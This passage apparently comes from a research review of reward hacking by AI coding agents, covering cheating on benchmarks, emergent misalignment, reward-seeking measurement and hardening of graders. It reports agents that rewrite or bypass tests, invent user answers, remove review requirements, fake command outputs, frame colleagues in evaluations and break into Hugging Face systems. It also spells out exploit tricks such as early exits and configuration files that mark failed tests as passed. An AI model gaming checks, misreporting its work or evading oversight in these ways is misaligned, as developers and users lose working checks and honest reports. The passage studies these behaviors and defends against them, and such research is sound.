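Repeated failure may also make agents more likely to cheat. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent.

*ImpossibleBench* found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's decision to game a task depended partly on its beliefs about the grader's ability, the level of oversight and whether partial success would earn points. This suggests that an agent may respond to a grader it cannot see if it has some idea of how the grader works.

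### The effect of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, yet R1-Zero cheated in 13.9 percent of Thaman's runs and V3 in 0.6 percent. The difference appeared in all four families of tasks. Reinforcement learning is an obvious possible explanation, but R1-Zero also lacked V3's supervised training on example answers, so Thaman treats the comparison as strong evidence of an association rather than a controlled experiment.

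In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) made a better comparison by testing four pairs of open models. In each pair, the developer had produced the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning for reasoning. They used eight settings, five of them outside programming. An action counted as cheating if it scored well but neither the developers nor the users intended it. For example, a customer service agent could withhold its feedback link from angry customers, a sales agent could log invalid sales to reach a quota, and a data-entry agent could invent a summary of an article whose file was empty.

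In all four pairs, the later model's cheating rate was 32 to 170 percent higher than the earlier model's. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the programming settings and rose by 43 percent in the others. If the reasoning training taught models to cheat, we would expect a larger increase in programming, because the training used programming and mathematics problems. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from transcripts of other reasoning models.

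Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since several earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. The researchers had no access to the training runs, so they could not tell whether training had rewarded similar cheats or had taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

Letting a finished model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested cheated more often at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models cheated at least as often with reasoning switched off as at any other setting.

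Reinforcement learning does not make frequent cheating inevitable. The Claude 4.5 models never cheated on the standard tasks, and Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one component of the broader process that produced them.

### Asking agents not to cheat

METR tested whether instructions would stop o3 from cheating on one RE-Bench task by adding different ones to the prompt and running the model 20 times with each. Telling it to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of the 20 runs, although METR thought the model could probably tell that the scenario was contrived. In a small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions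 did not help, but one that described the situation more fully reduced the number to three in ten.

Instructions had a much larger effect in *ImpossibleBench*. On contest problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent under the strictest ones. For o3, the rate fell from more than 85 percent to 33 percent. The change was smaller on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66 to 54 percent.

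Part of the difference may be that the strictest instructions told the agent to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests, whereas METR's mostly told it what to avoid. In a further experiment on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, agents could end the run by asking for human help. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly found that permission to give up sharply reduced cheating by OpenAI's and xAI's models but did not reduce it in the others.

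Forbidding the specific trick worked on every model tested except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely cheated in these settings anyway. But developers usually don't know in advance which trick to forbid, as the researchers did.

### Whether stronger models cheat more

The studies seem to disagree about whether more capable models cheat more.

| Study | What counts as cheating | Relation to capability |
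|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench* | Passing tests that contradict the task | Stronger models generally cheat more, but newer Claude models cheat less than Sonnet 3.7 |
| Gabor and colleagues | Hard-coding answers or altering tests | Among Anthropic's reasoning models, stronger ones cheat less |
| Zhao and colleagues | Passing visible tests but failing held-out ones | Weaker models have larger gaps |
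| Thaman | Taking a recorded shortcut, even with a correct answer | No consistent relation |

The definitions explain much of this. Suppose a weaker model can solve 50 of 100 tasks and cheats on 20 percent of the rest, which makes ten cheats. A stronger model solves 90 and cheats on 60 percent of the rest, which makes six, so it looks more honest. If every task were impossible, the stronger model would cheat 60 times and the weaker model 20 times. *ImpossibleBench* measures the second situation. It also counts only successful cheats, which raises the rates of stronger models because satisfying two contradictory tests takes some skill. SpecBench's gap includes honest failures, which makes the gap larger for weaker models because they fail more often.

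Capability does not fully explain which models cheat. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of Thaman's tasks, but only o3 cheated on the standard versions. Differences in their training are the more likely reason. A stronger model may also do users less harm on routine work because it seldom needs a shortcut, yet be more likely than a weaker model to take one when it gets stuck.

How often even a single model cheats depends heavily on the task. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was among the most honest models in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' mostly non-programming settings, but it stood out for cheating on contest problems with sound tests in Gabor and colleagues' *EvilGenie*. GPT-5 hard-coded answers to four of the nine *EvilGenie* problems with faulty tests, but it almost never cheated on contest problems in *ImpossibleBench* when it had similar tools. Gabor and colleagues suggest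 that models may be more willing to hard-code a valid answer that the tests happen to require than a wrong one.

### Cheating in ordinary use

Benchmarks deliberately include ways to pass tests without solving the task, and they involve no real users. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that studies based on benchmark runs miss how developers experience agents' failures. Developers usually don't score an agent. They rely on automated checks, code review and the agent's own account of its work, and an agent can game any of these.

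*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), by the AI research lab Transluce, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for such behavior. It defined "overselling" as making work sound more complete or better tested than the evidence supported, and "monitor evasion" as weakening a check or review without the user's permission. Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a detailed rubric. A case counted as severe if the behavior was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

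In one severe case, a project's settings required a reviewer's approval before new code could join the main version. The agent removed the requirement, added its code and then restored the requirement. In another, an agent was supposed to ask a user 16 questions, but a faulty tool returned blank replies. The agent invented all the answers and recorded them as the user's decisions. In a less dramatic example, closer to the benchmarks, an agent faced with many errors in test files set the error checker to skip those files.

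In the public SWE-chat dataset, Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9 percent of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8 percent. In sessions from its own staff, the rates were 0.0 and 0.1 percent. Across both sources, each behavior appeared in about 1.1 percent of sessions.

These figures come from a narrow sample. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit review rules that agents could break. Many other sessions had no review process to evade. Transluce also marked a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, and its judges had difficulty spotting omissions. The rates could therefore be quite different among other users. The results also can't be used to rank models, because different models did different work. The study does show that serious cases occur even when no researcher has set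 up a situation to provoke them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online.

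OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behavior partly to tasks that the agents could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up. Those most involved used an exceptional amount of reasoning, and some turned to riskier methods as they went on.

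Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior for METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents took only about four hours to find a general way to produce flags without solving the tasks. About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

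The agents continued because they had misjudged the scorer. Some had read ExploitGym's published paper and code, which describe an extra check that the agent found the flag by exploiting the intended flaw, and concluded that their flags would not count. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the extra check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

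OpenAI also says that training may have contributed to the later behavior. During a run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced this. One agent told to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI has not published an experiment confirming that this training contributed to the later behavior, but the explanation fits the evidence from paired models.

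OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident. Staff had also seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was.

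Some agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and left without taking part. Wijk and colleagues found that agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, although many experimented with disguising their cheating from the scorer. Agents deliberately faked command outputs in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, and the fakes the investigators saw were obviously tests of the method.

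The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI reported that its own customers' data was unaffected. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also expanding training that rewards agents for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The *ImpossibleBench* results support this expansion, since giving OpenAI's models an explicit way out greatly reduced their cheating.

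The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. In a later test, using ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software made the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. This figure comes only from OpenAI, since the independent investigators did not assess its safeguards or planned fixes.

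## What models learn from rewarded cheating beyond the cheat itself

A coding agent that earns a reward by overwriting a test may learn only that trick, in which case a developer can fix the problem by protecting the test. But the agent may also learn to work out what any grader rewards and produce it, or become more willing to deceive people generally. Either change would affect tasks that have no tests. Experiments since late 2025 show that the effects of rewarded cheating can spread to unrelated tasks, though the extent varies greatly between models.

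### From fooling tests to framing a colleague

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to misbehave in those other ways.

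The researchers started with a model that had been trained to predict text but had not yet been through reinforcement learning. They trained it on synthetic documents describing three ways to fool a test runner. A program can exit with a success code before any test fails, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or add a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. After a short warm-up on coding transcripts, the model went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks that were open to these exploits, and it began to use them. The researchers then gave it six evaluations, which included opportunities to frame a colleague and to disrupt a monitoring system. The documents alone had not made the model more misaligned, so the rewarded cheating was the likely cause. In another version of the experiment, the researchers described the exploits in the prompt instead of in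 training documents.

Researchers outside Anthropic could not repeat this experiment directly because they lacked Claude's weights and Anthropic's environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), using four open models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, hard programming contest problems and the same three exploits. They also wrote a stricter judge, because the original judges had marked some confused or garbled answers from small models as misaligned.

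When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most training settings. When information about the exploits came only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat, but OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often the Olmo models then misbehaved, with two training runs for each model size.

| Run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Misaligned answers to questions about alignment | Overall score |
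|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 5.7% |

Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same way but with the exploits disabled. The larger Olmo model scored significantly higher overall than its comparison model. The result for the smaller one was less clear, because its comparison model had also become somewhat more misaligned. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat but its overall score fell.

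Framing a colleague doesn't help a model pass a programming test, so these models probably learned more than the three tricks. But most of the increase in bad behavior came from one evaluation, and a general turn toward bad behavior should have shown up across the evaluations.

In two of the four models, training on the documents about cheating raised the misalignment score before reinforcement learning began. Such training may therefore account for some of the misconduct that studies attribute to rewarded cheating.

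Golechha and colleagues suggested several reasons why their results were weaker than Anthropic's. Three exploits are easy to memorize, so their models may never have needed a general strategy. Open models may also associate cheating less strongly with wrongdoing, or have a weaker sense of being a particular assistant, and so be less likely to generalize from doing something bad to being bad. None of these explanations has been tested. In a few runs, a stronger KL penalty produced models that cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt, and these models showed less misconduct elsewhere. The wider effect may have been smaller in these models, or only harder to see.

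### Reward-seeking in an o3 training run

Reward-seeking is a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. It differs from reward hacking in that a model can skip difficult tests out of habit without representing a grader, while a reward-seeking model will behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior. This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developer's intentions give the same answers whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends.

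Researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They did this by training models on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models sometimes recognized this as a test and gave the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

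In one set of documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. They then compared the two copies:

grader gap = share using comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share using comprehensions when leadership prefers them

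If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 percent of programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. The test needs an authority with the opposing preference because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. A change in style therefore did not show whom the model was trying to please.

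To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, which they attribute to weak training.

They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. At each stage they trained 36 copies, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, leadership and a fictional European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against each of the others. Their preferences among the other three changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive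 to authority. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, for example, but smaller and less consistent on programming exercises from a public benchmark.

A preference for one kind of loop is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing at all costs while leadership wanted honesty; in the other, these were reversed.

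| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before training on any documents, the late model had already broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate, so most of the change came from learning that the grader valued honesty. This suggests that a reward-seeking model can be honest as long as it thinks honesty is being graded. A second test, in which models could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. But the documents described situations much like the promise test, so the gap could be smaller on less familiar dilemmas.

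On tests aimed at reward-seeking, both the early and late models reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, so their written reasoning would not have revealed this change.

The same method links reward-seeking to cheating. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had separately trained two open models to reward hack. This training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the work, notes that this difference matches Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat. The training changed how the models wrote ordinary code, on tasks where style did not affect whether the code worked.

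The growth seen in o3 may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a researcher writing as vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect.

### How a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how training can make an unrewarded trait more common. For a trait that one can recognize from the prompt and answer alone,

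change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω and s

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's answers show a trait, and one step makes those answers 1.1 times as likely and the rest 0.9 times as likely. The covariance is 0.05, so the trait rises from 50 to 55 percent of answers. The formula doesn't include the reward, so the change depends only on whether answers with the trait gained probability, whatever the reason. A trait that no answer shows cannot spread this way, even if it would be useful.

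The researchers tested the formula on a model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each shown with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test, and the formula closely tracked the change. Copying a correct suggestion earns the reward directly, so this case is closer to a shortcut that persists after it stops working than to a trait that merely accompanies success.

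Reward-seeking might outcompete individual tricks because training can reinforce it in more environments. If a model trains in 100 environments, each with its own exploit, training reinforces each exploit only where it works, but it can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader checks in all 100. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however rare it is at the start. The hypothesis would fit the difference between the o3 run and the replications with three memorizable exploits, but those studies also differed in their models, scale and measurements.

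Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures at work in a training run. It is meant to trace a misaligned trait to the pressure that made it more common, so that developers can change that pressure instead of suppressing the behavior afterward.

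### Cheating passed from one agent to another

A cheat can also spread without further training, because agents often build on one another's code. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on documents about the three exploits, then with reinforcement learning, and all four learned to cheat. The researchers then gave other agents example programs that two of these models had written for different tasks. They counted a new program as a cheat only if it contained a known exploit, passed the vulnerable tests and failed a separate check that ran the solution directly.

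The table shows the share of programs that cheated after an agent had received ten examples.

| Agent receiving the examples | Examples mainly using a configuration file | Examples mainly using an early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Agents copied the configuration-file cheat more readily than a bare command to exit, possibly because a configuration file looks like an ordinary part of a test setup. Cheating rates that started low sometimes rose. After seeing the configuration-file examples, GPT-5.5 cheated in up to about 25 percent of the cases where it had failed a task and could revise its program using the error messages.

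Cheating models also passed on the strategy when they acted as planners. Every type of coding agent tested produced some cheats when following plain-language plans from the Qwen model that favored configuration files. Plans from an untrained model led to almost no cheats.

Hu and colleagues derived a condition for a rare cheat to become more common as agents pass code along a chain:

R = kθ/u

Each agent sees k example programs. θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one example is a cheat, and u is the chance that it passes when none are. The share of cheats grows if R = kθ/u is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With five examples and a θ of 10 percent, R is 1.25 when u is 40 percent and about 0.63 when u is 80 percent. More capable agents dilute the cheats with honest solutions, but agents write fewer honest solutions on hard tasks. In some chains of Gemini agents working on hard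 problems, cheating increased after the original cheater had left, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

Asking agents to check their own code reduced cheating in every agent tested. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that a program had passed the tests.

These results show that a model can adopt a cheat because the surrounding work makes it look normal. They do not show that the receiving agents acquired a lasting disposition, because the agents' weights never changed.

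### What carries over to ordinary models

MacDiarmid et al., Golechha et al. and Hu et al. all planted knowledge of exploits in models or prompts, which made cheating far more likely to start. This is partly realistic, since models learn from public text that includes manuals for testing software and articles about reward hacking. But such material is normally mixed with a vast amount of other text, whereas Golechha et al. trained on about 70,000 invented documents without mixing in anything else.

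The o3 experiment did not plant exploits, and it used invented documents only to measure what the model had already learned in training. Its main limitation is that it tested intermediate versions of o3 without safety training, so the model that OpenAI released might have behaved differently. Safety training might not remove the tendency to seek reward, however. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model with this tendency can pass such training by behaving well whenever it expects a grader to check.

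Evidence from models that had neither feature is less direct. The paired open models described in the previous section had been through their developers' normal reasoning training, and the later models cheated more on average even outside programming, though partly because they were more capable. Anthropic's reports, which Højmark and colleagues summarize, describe internal signs that its models attend to graders. A monitor of internal activity detected such signs in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Researchers also found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easier to exploit, and that altering its representation of the grader lowered its training reward. The drop in reward shows that awareness of the grader influenced what the model did, though it doesn't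 show that the model put the grader before the user.

Much of this evidence fits a narrower reading, in which a model learns what is allowed in a particular kind of situation, such as exploiting weak tests in a coding environment, and applies this lesson only in situations that look similar. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given type of task, and note that a model might reason about graders when coding but not in ordinary conversation. Inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed, can partly prevent the wider misconduct. This suggests that a model learns less disobedience from cheating when it has permission to cheat.

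The narrower reading does not easily explain why a model trained on contest problems would frame a colleague. It better explains the o3 results, because the honesty tests resembled the agentic tasks developers train such models on. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a position between the two, describing current misbehavior as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like a general drive to score well. That describes the o3 run reasonably well. The evidence that ordinary training also produces sabotage or malice is much weaker.

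## Hardening the environments in which models are trained and tested

Rewarding a model for cheating can change how it behaves on other tasks, so developers have good reason to make sure cheating isn't rewarded. One way is to harden the environment by closing the gaps that let an agent pass without doing the task. This is mostly ordinary software security, and it sharply reduces successful cheating. But the best results so far come from graders whose code the attacker cannot see. Strong models that can read the code still often find a way to pass without doing the task.

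### The usual steps

Published accounts of this work describe similar steps:

1. Run the grader in a separate container (a sealed-off software environment), and copy in only the agent's finished work.
2. Rebuild the program from the agent's source code, so that nothing the agent compiled or left running affects the score.
3. Delete later versions of the project from its history, since they may contain the official fix.
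4. Cut off network access, or limit it to what the task requires.
5. Grade with hidden tests, and alter any public ones so that memorized answers fail.
6. Attack the grader before using it, by trying to pass without doing the task.
7. Read transcripts of agents' work for cheats that got through, then repair the grader and attack it again.

### A worked example

Zeng, Liu and Lin (November 2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, describe a coding benchmark whose graders treat the agent's code as potentially hostile. It has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one project. In one task, an agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language and then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. The paper sorts shortcuts into four classes. For each class, the table gives an attack that worked on an early version of a grader and the defense that now stops it.

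| Kind of shortcut | Attack that worked at first | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the grader | A background process overwrote the recorded score with a pass | Send the score through a channel that the agent's code cannot write to |
| Memorizing expected outputs | An encryption function stored its answers and returned them when an input came up again | Change the inputs on every timed call |
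| Delegating the work | A small program unpacked and ran the official software that the agent was meant to rewrite | Scan every file the agent can write, including compressed ones, for the original code |
| Passing checks without doing the work | A settings change switched off warnings about outdated code | Capture the warnings inside the running program, where settings cannot hide them |

The stored answers made the encryption function look 194 times as fast as the original, while the benchmark's own solution was 38 times as fast.

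The grader also runs the agent's program under an account that cannot read the expected outputs. Before this change, a program written for another task opened the answer file and passed 62 of 133 test cases. If a build fails or fewer tests run than expected, the agent gets no credit, so it gains nothing by preventing tests from running.

An agent could write the expected outputs of a public test suite into its program, so the grader for a task based on the Ethereum blockchain also uses copies of the official tests with altered account balances and other values. To prevent delegation, 56 of the 69 tasks limit the agent's network access to the model itself. The PHP and Ruby graders also compare the structure of the agent's code with the original's, which can expose a copy with renamed variables.

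The last class requires working out how a program could score well without doing the full task. A page-layout engine that gave every element the most common display setting would get most of them right, so the grader credits an element only if all its layout values are correct. An interpreter that never reported an error could pass many tests by running every program to the end, so the Lua grader includes programs that must stop with an error.

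These defenses are ordinary, but many of them fit only one kind of task, and someone had to think of each attack first. The developers attacked their own graders, so the results show only that the attacks they knew about now fail. Zeng, Liu and Lin acknowledge that some graders may still miss a required behavior or reject a correct solution.

### Automating attack and repair

To see how common such weaknesses are, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks (*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, 2026). The models found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22 percent. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of 89 tasks were exploitable.

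In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Agents passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like the display server, or by replacing the command that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the expected text. Blocking one of these tricks would have left the other two open.

The researchers therefore built a system that repeatedly attacks and repairs the grader. It first runs a known correct solution, records which files that solution changes, and copies only those files to an isolated grader. One agent then attacks the grader, whose code it can see, and another proposes a repair. The system accepts a repair only if a reviewer finds that it keeps the important checks, if saved correct solutions still pass, and if a fresh agent can still solve the task. The attacker then tries again, for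 up to 15 rounds.

A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks in this way. The table shows how often the stronger Claude Opus 5 then succeeded when told to cheat.

| What the attacker knew | Original grader | After isolation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

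Hardening the tasks made them only slightly more difficult to solve honestly. Opus 5 solved the original tasks in 93.1 percent of attempts and the hardened ones in 91.2 percent. Without the checks on proposed repairs, the rate on the hardened tasks would have been 71.2 percent, because some repairs blocked correct solutions.

Isolation did almost nothing against an attacker that could read the grader's code, because such an attacker could submit files that misled the grader without altering it. In one task, the tests used a function to compare numbers, and the attacker replaced it with one that did nothing. The repairing agent wrote its own comparison function, but the attacker overwrote that too. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. After the final repairs, Opus 5 failed all three of its attempts on that task.

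The success rate of attackers who could read the code fell from 96.1 to 76.8 percent in the first two rounds, but only to 63.1 percent after 13 more. Much of the protection therefore depends on attackers not seeing the code. This is a concern for training, because a model attempts so many tasks that it could learn a hidden grader's weaknesses by trial and error. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues did not test how their repairs affect reinforcement learning.

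### Agents that looked for another way in

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in the training of a coding model with 80 billion parameters. The Qwen team had removed the usual ways of finding the official fix from each project, including links to online copies of the project. But late in reinforcement learning, agents began trying to restore those links, make a new copy of the project from GitHub, or download its history with general-purpose tools.

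Agents also need the network to install packages and read documentation, so the team blocked only commands that contained both a link to a code repository and the name of a network tool. After each block, the team told the agent what it had done wrong.

In the report's comparison, agents trained without this blocker learned to recover the official fix with various Git commands as they became more capable. After reading transcripts from training with the blocker, the team judged that the cheating had been "effectively eliminated". The average run also grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team took as a sign that the model had learned to work on longer problems.

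But a rule that looks for particular words is easy to evade. For example, an agent could assemble the forbidden address from pieces inside a script. Someone reading the transcript would notice this only if they recognized what the script was doing.

*SWE-Master* (2026) describes another coding agent whose developers also intercepted its attempts to fetch the solution and responded with a warning. When they later tested the model without restrictions on Git commands, its score fell slightly. The paper suggests that the model was bad at this kind of cheating because it had never practiced it successfully. If so, blocking a cheat during training may have a lasting benefit, though a small change in one model's score is weak evidence.

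Broader bans would interfere with legitimate work. Gui notes that many of the Git commands agents use to look for a fix are common in ordinary programming. Other behavior is harder to excuse, such as searching the system's settings for a way around a network block.

In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), the Qwen team measured how often runs with shortcuts still passed after it had cleaned project histories and disabled unnecessary network access. Runs in which agents tampered with the testing setup passed 41 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all runs. Agents may have tampered mostly when they were already stuck, so this doesn't prove that tampering never helped. Agents retrieved a published solution in only 4.3 percent of runs, but 72 percent of those runs passed.

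The team therefore added a monitor that checked the record of each run for suspicious ways of getting information and penalized them. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searched recent transcripts for new tricks, and the team added those that recurred to the monitor's list. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
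| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. The gain in honest passes is large, but it was measured with the same monitor used in training, so any shortcut missing from the monitor's list would count as an honest pass.

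The Qwen team concludes more generally that no single way of checking work is enough. It wants a verifier to be practical for large-scale training, to reflect what the user wants, and to withstand optimization. Tests miss much of what the user wants, and models used as judges are too easy to exploit. Expert reviewers avoid both problems but cannot check millions of runs. The team therefore argues that developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers as models improve. Its own training runs are consistent with this conclusion but do not prove it.

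### What remains after an audit

The measured rate of exploitable tasks depends heavily on the attacker and on how the auditor counts. In the June 2026 version of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan reported that 28.6 percent of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted a wrong fix. Comparing each exploit with the official fix showed that three of the 14 flagged tasks had accepted only correct code, which lowers the rate to the 22 percent given earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.

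Both attackers had also seen part of the official fix. The rate for the newer one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, fell from 58 to 32 percent without this help, which a model in training would not normally have. In R2E-Gym, a collection built for training coding agents, two to four of the 16 tasks Rajan could test were exploitable.

Repairs can introduce new errors. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the exploits, the official fix failed 62 percent of the tests that ran properly, so using them as rewards would have penalized correct work. In a run without a check against the official fix, a judging model classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the new tests confirmed only one. A later procedure that ran every new test on both the official fix and the wrong one produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training set.

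Even a careful human repair can leave many loopholes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the developers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version and repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. They also documented the exploits they had seen and included countermeasures. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks and found exploits in 23. One task required a security option that rejects dangerous arguments, but its tests accepted a version that rejected only the two arguments they contained. Rajan lists several other projects as strengthening tests or correcting unearned passes, including the separately published *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026).

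Some newer benchmarks resisted the same attacks much better. The attacks worked on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. These counts are minimums, since the attacker had only one attempt with the tests visible and one without.

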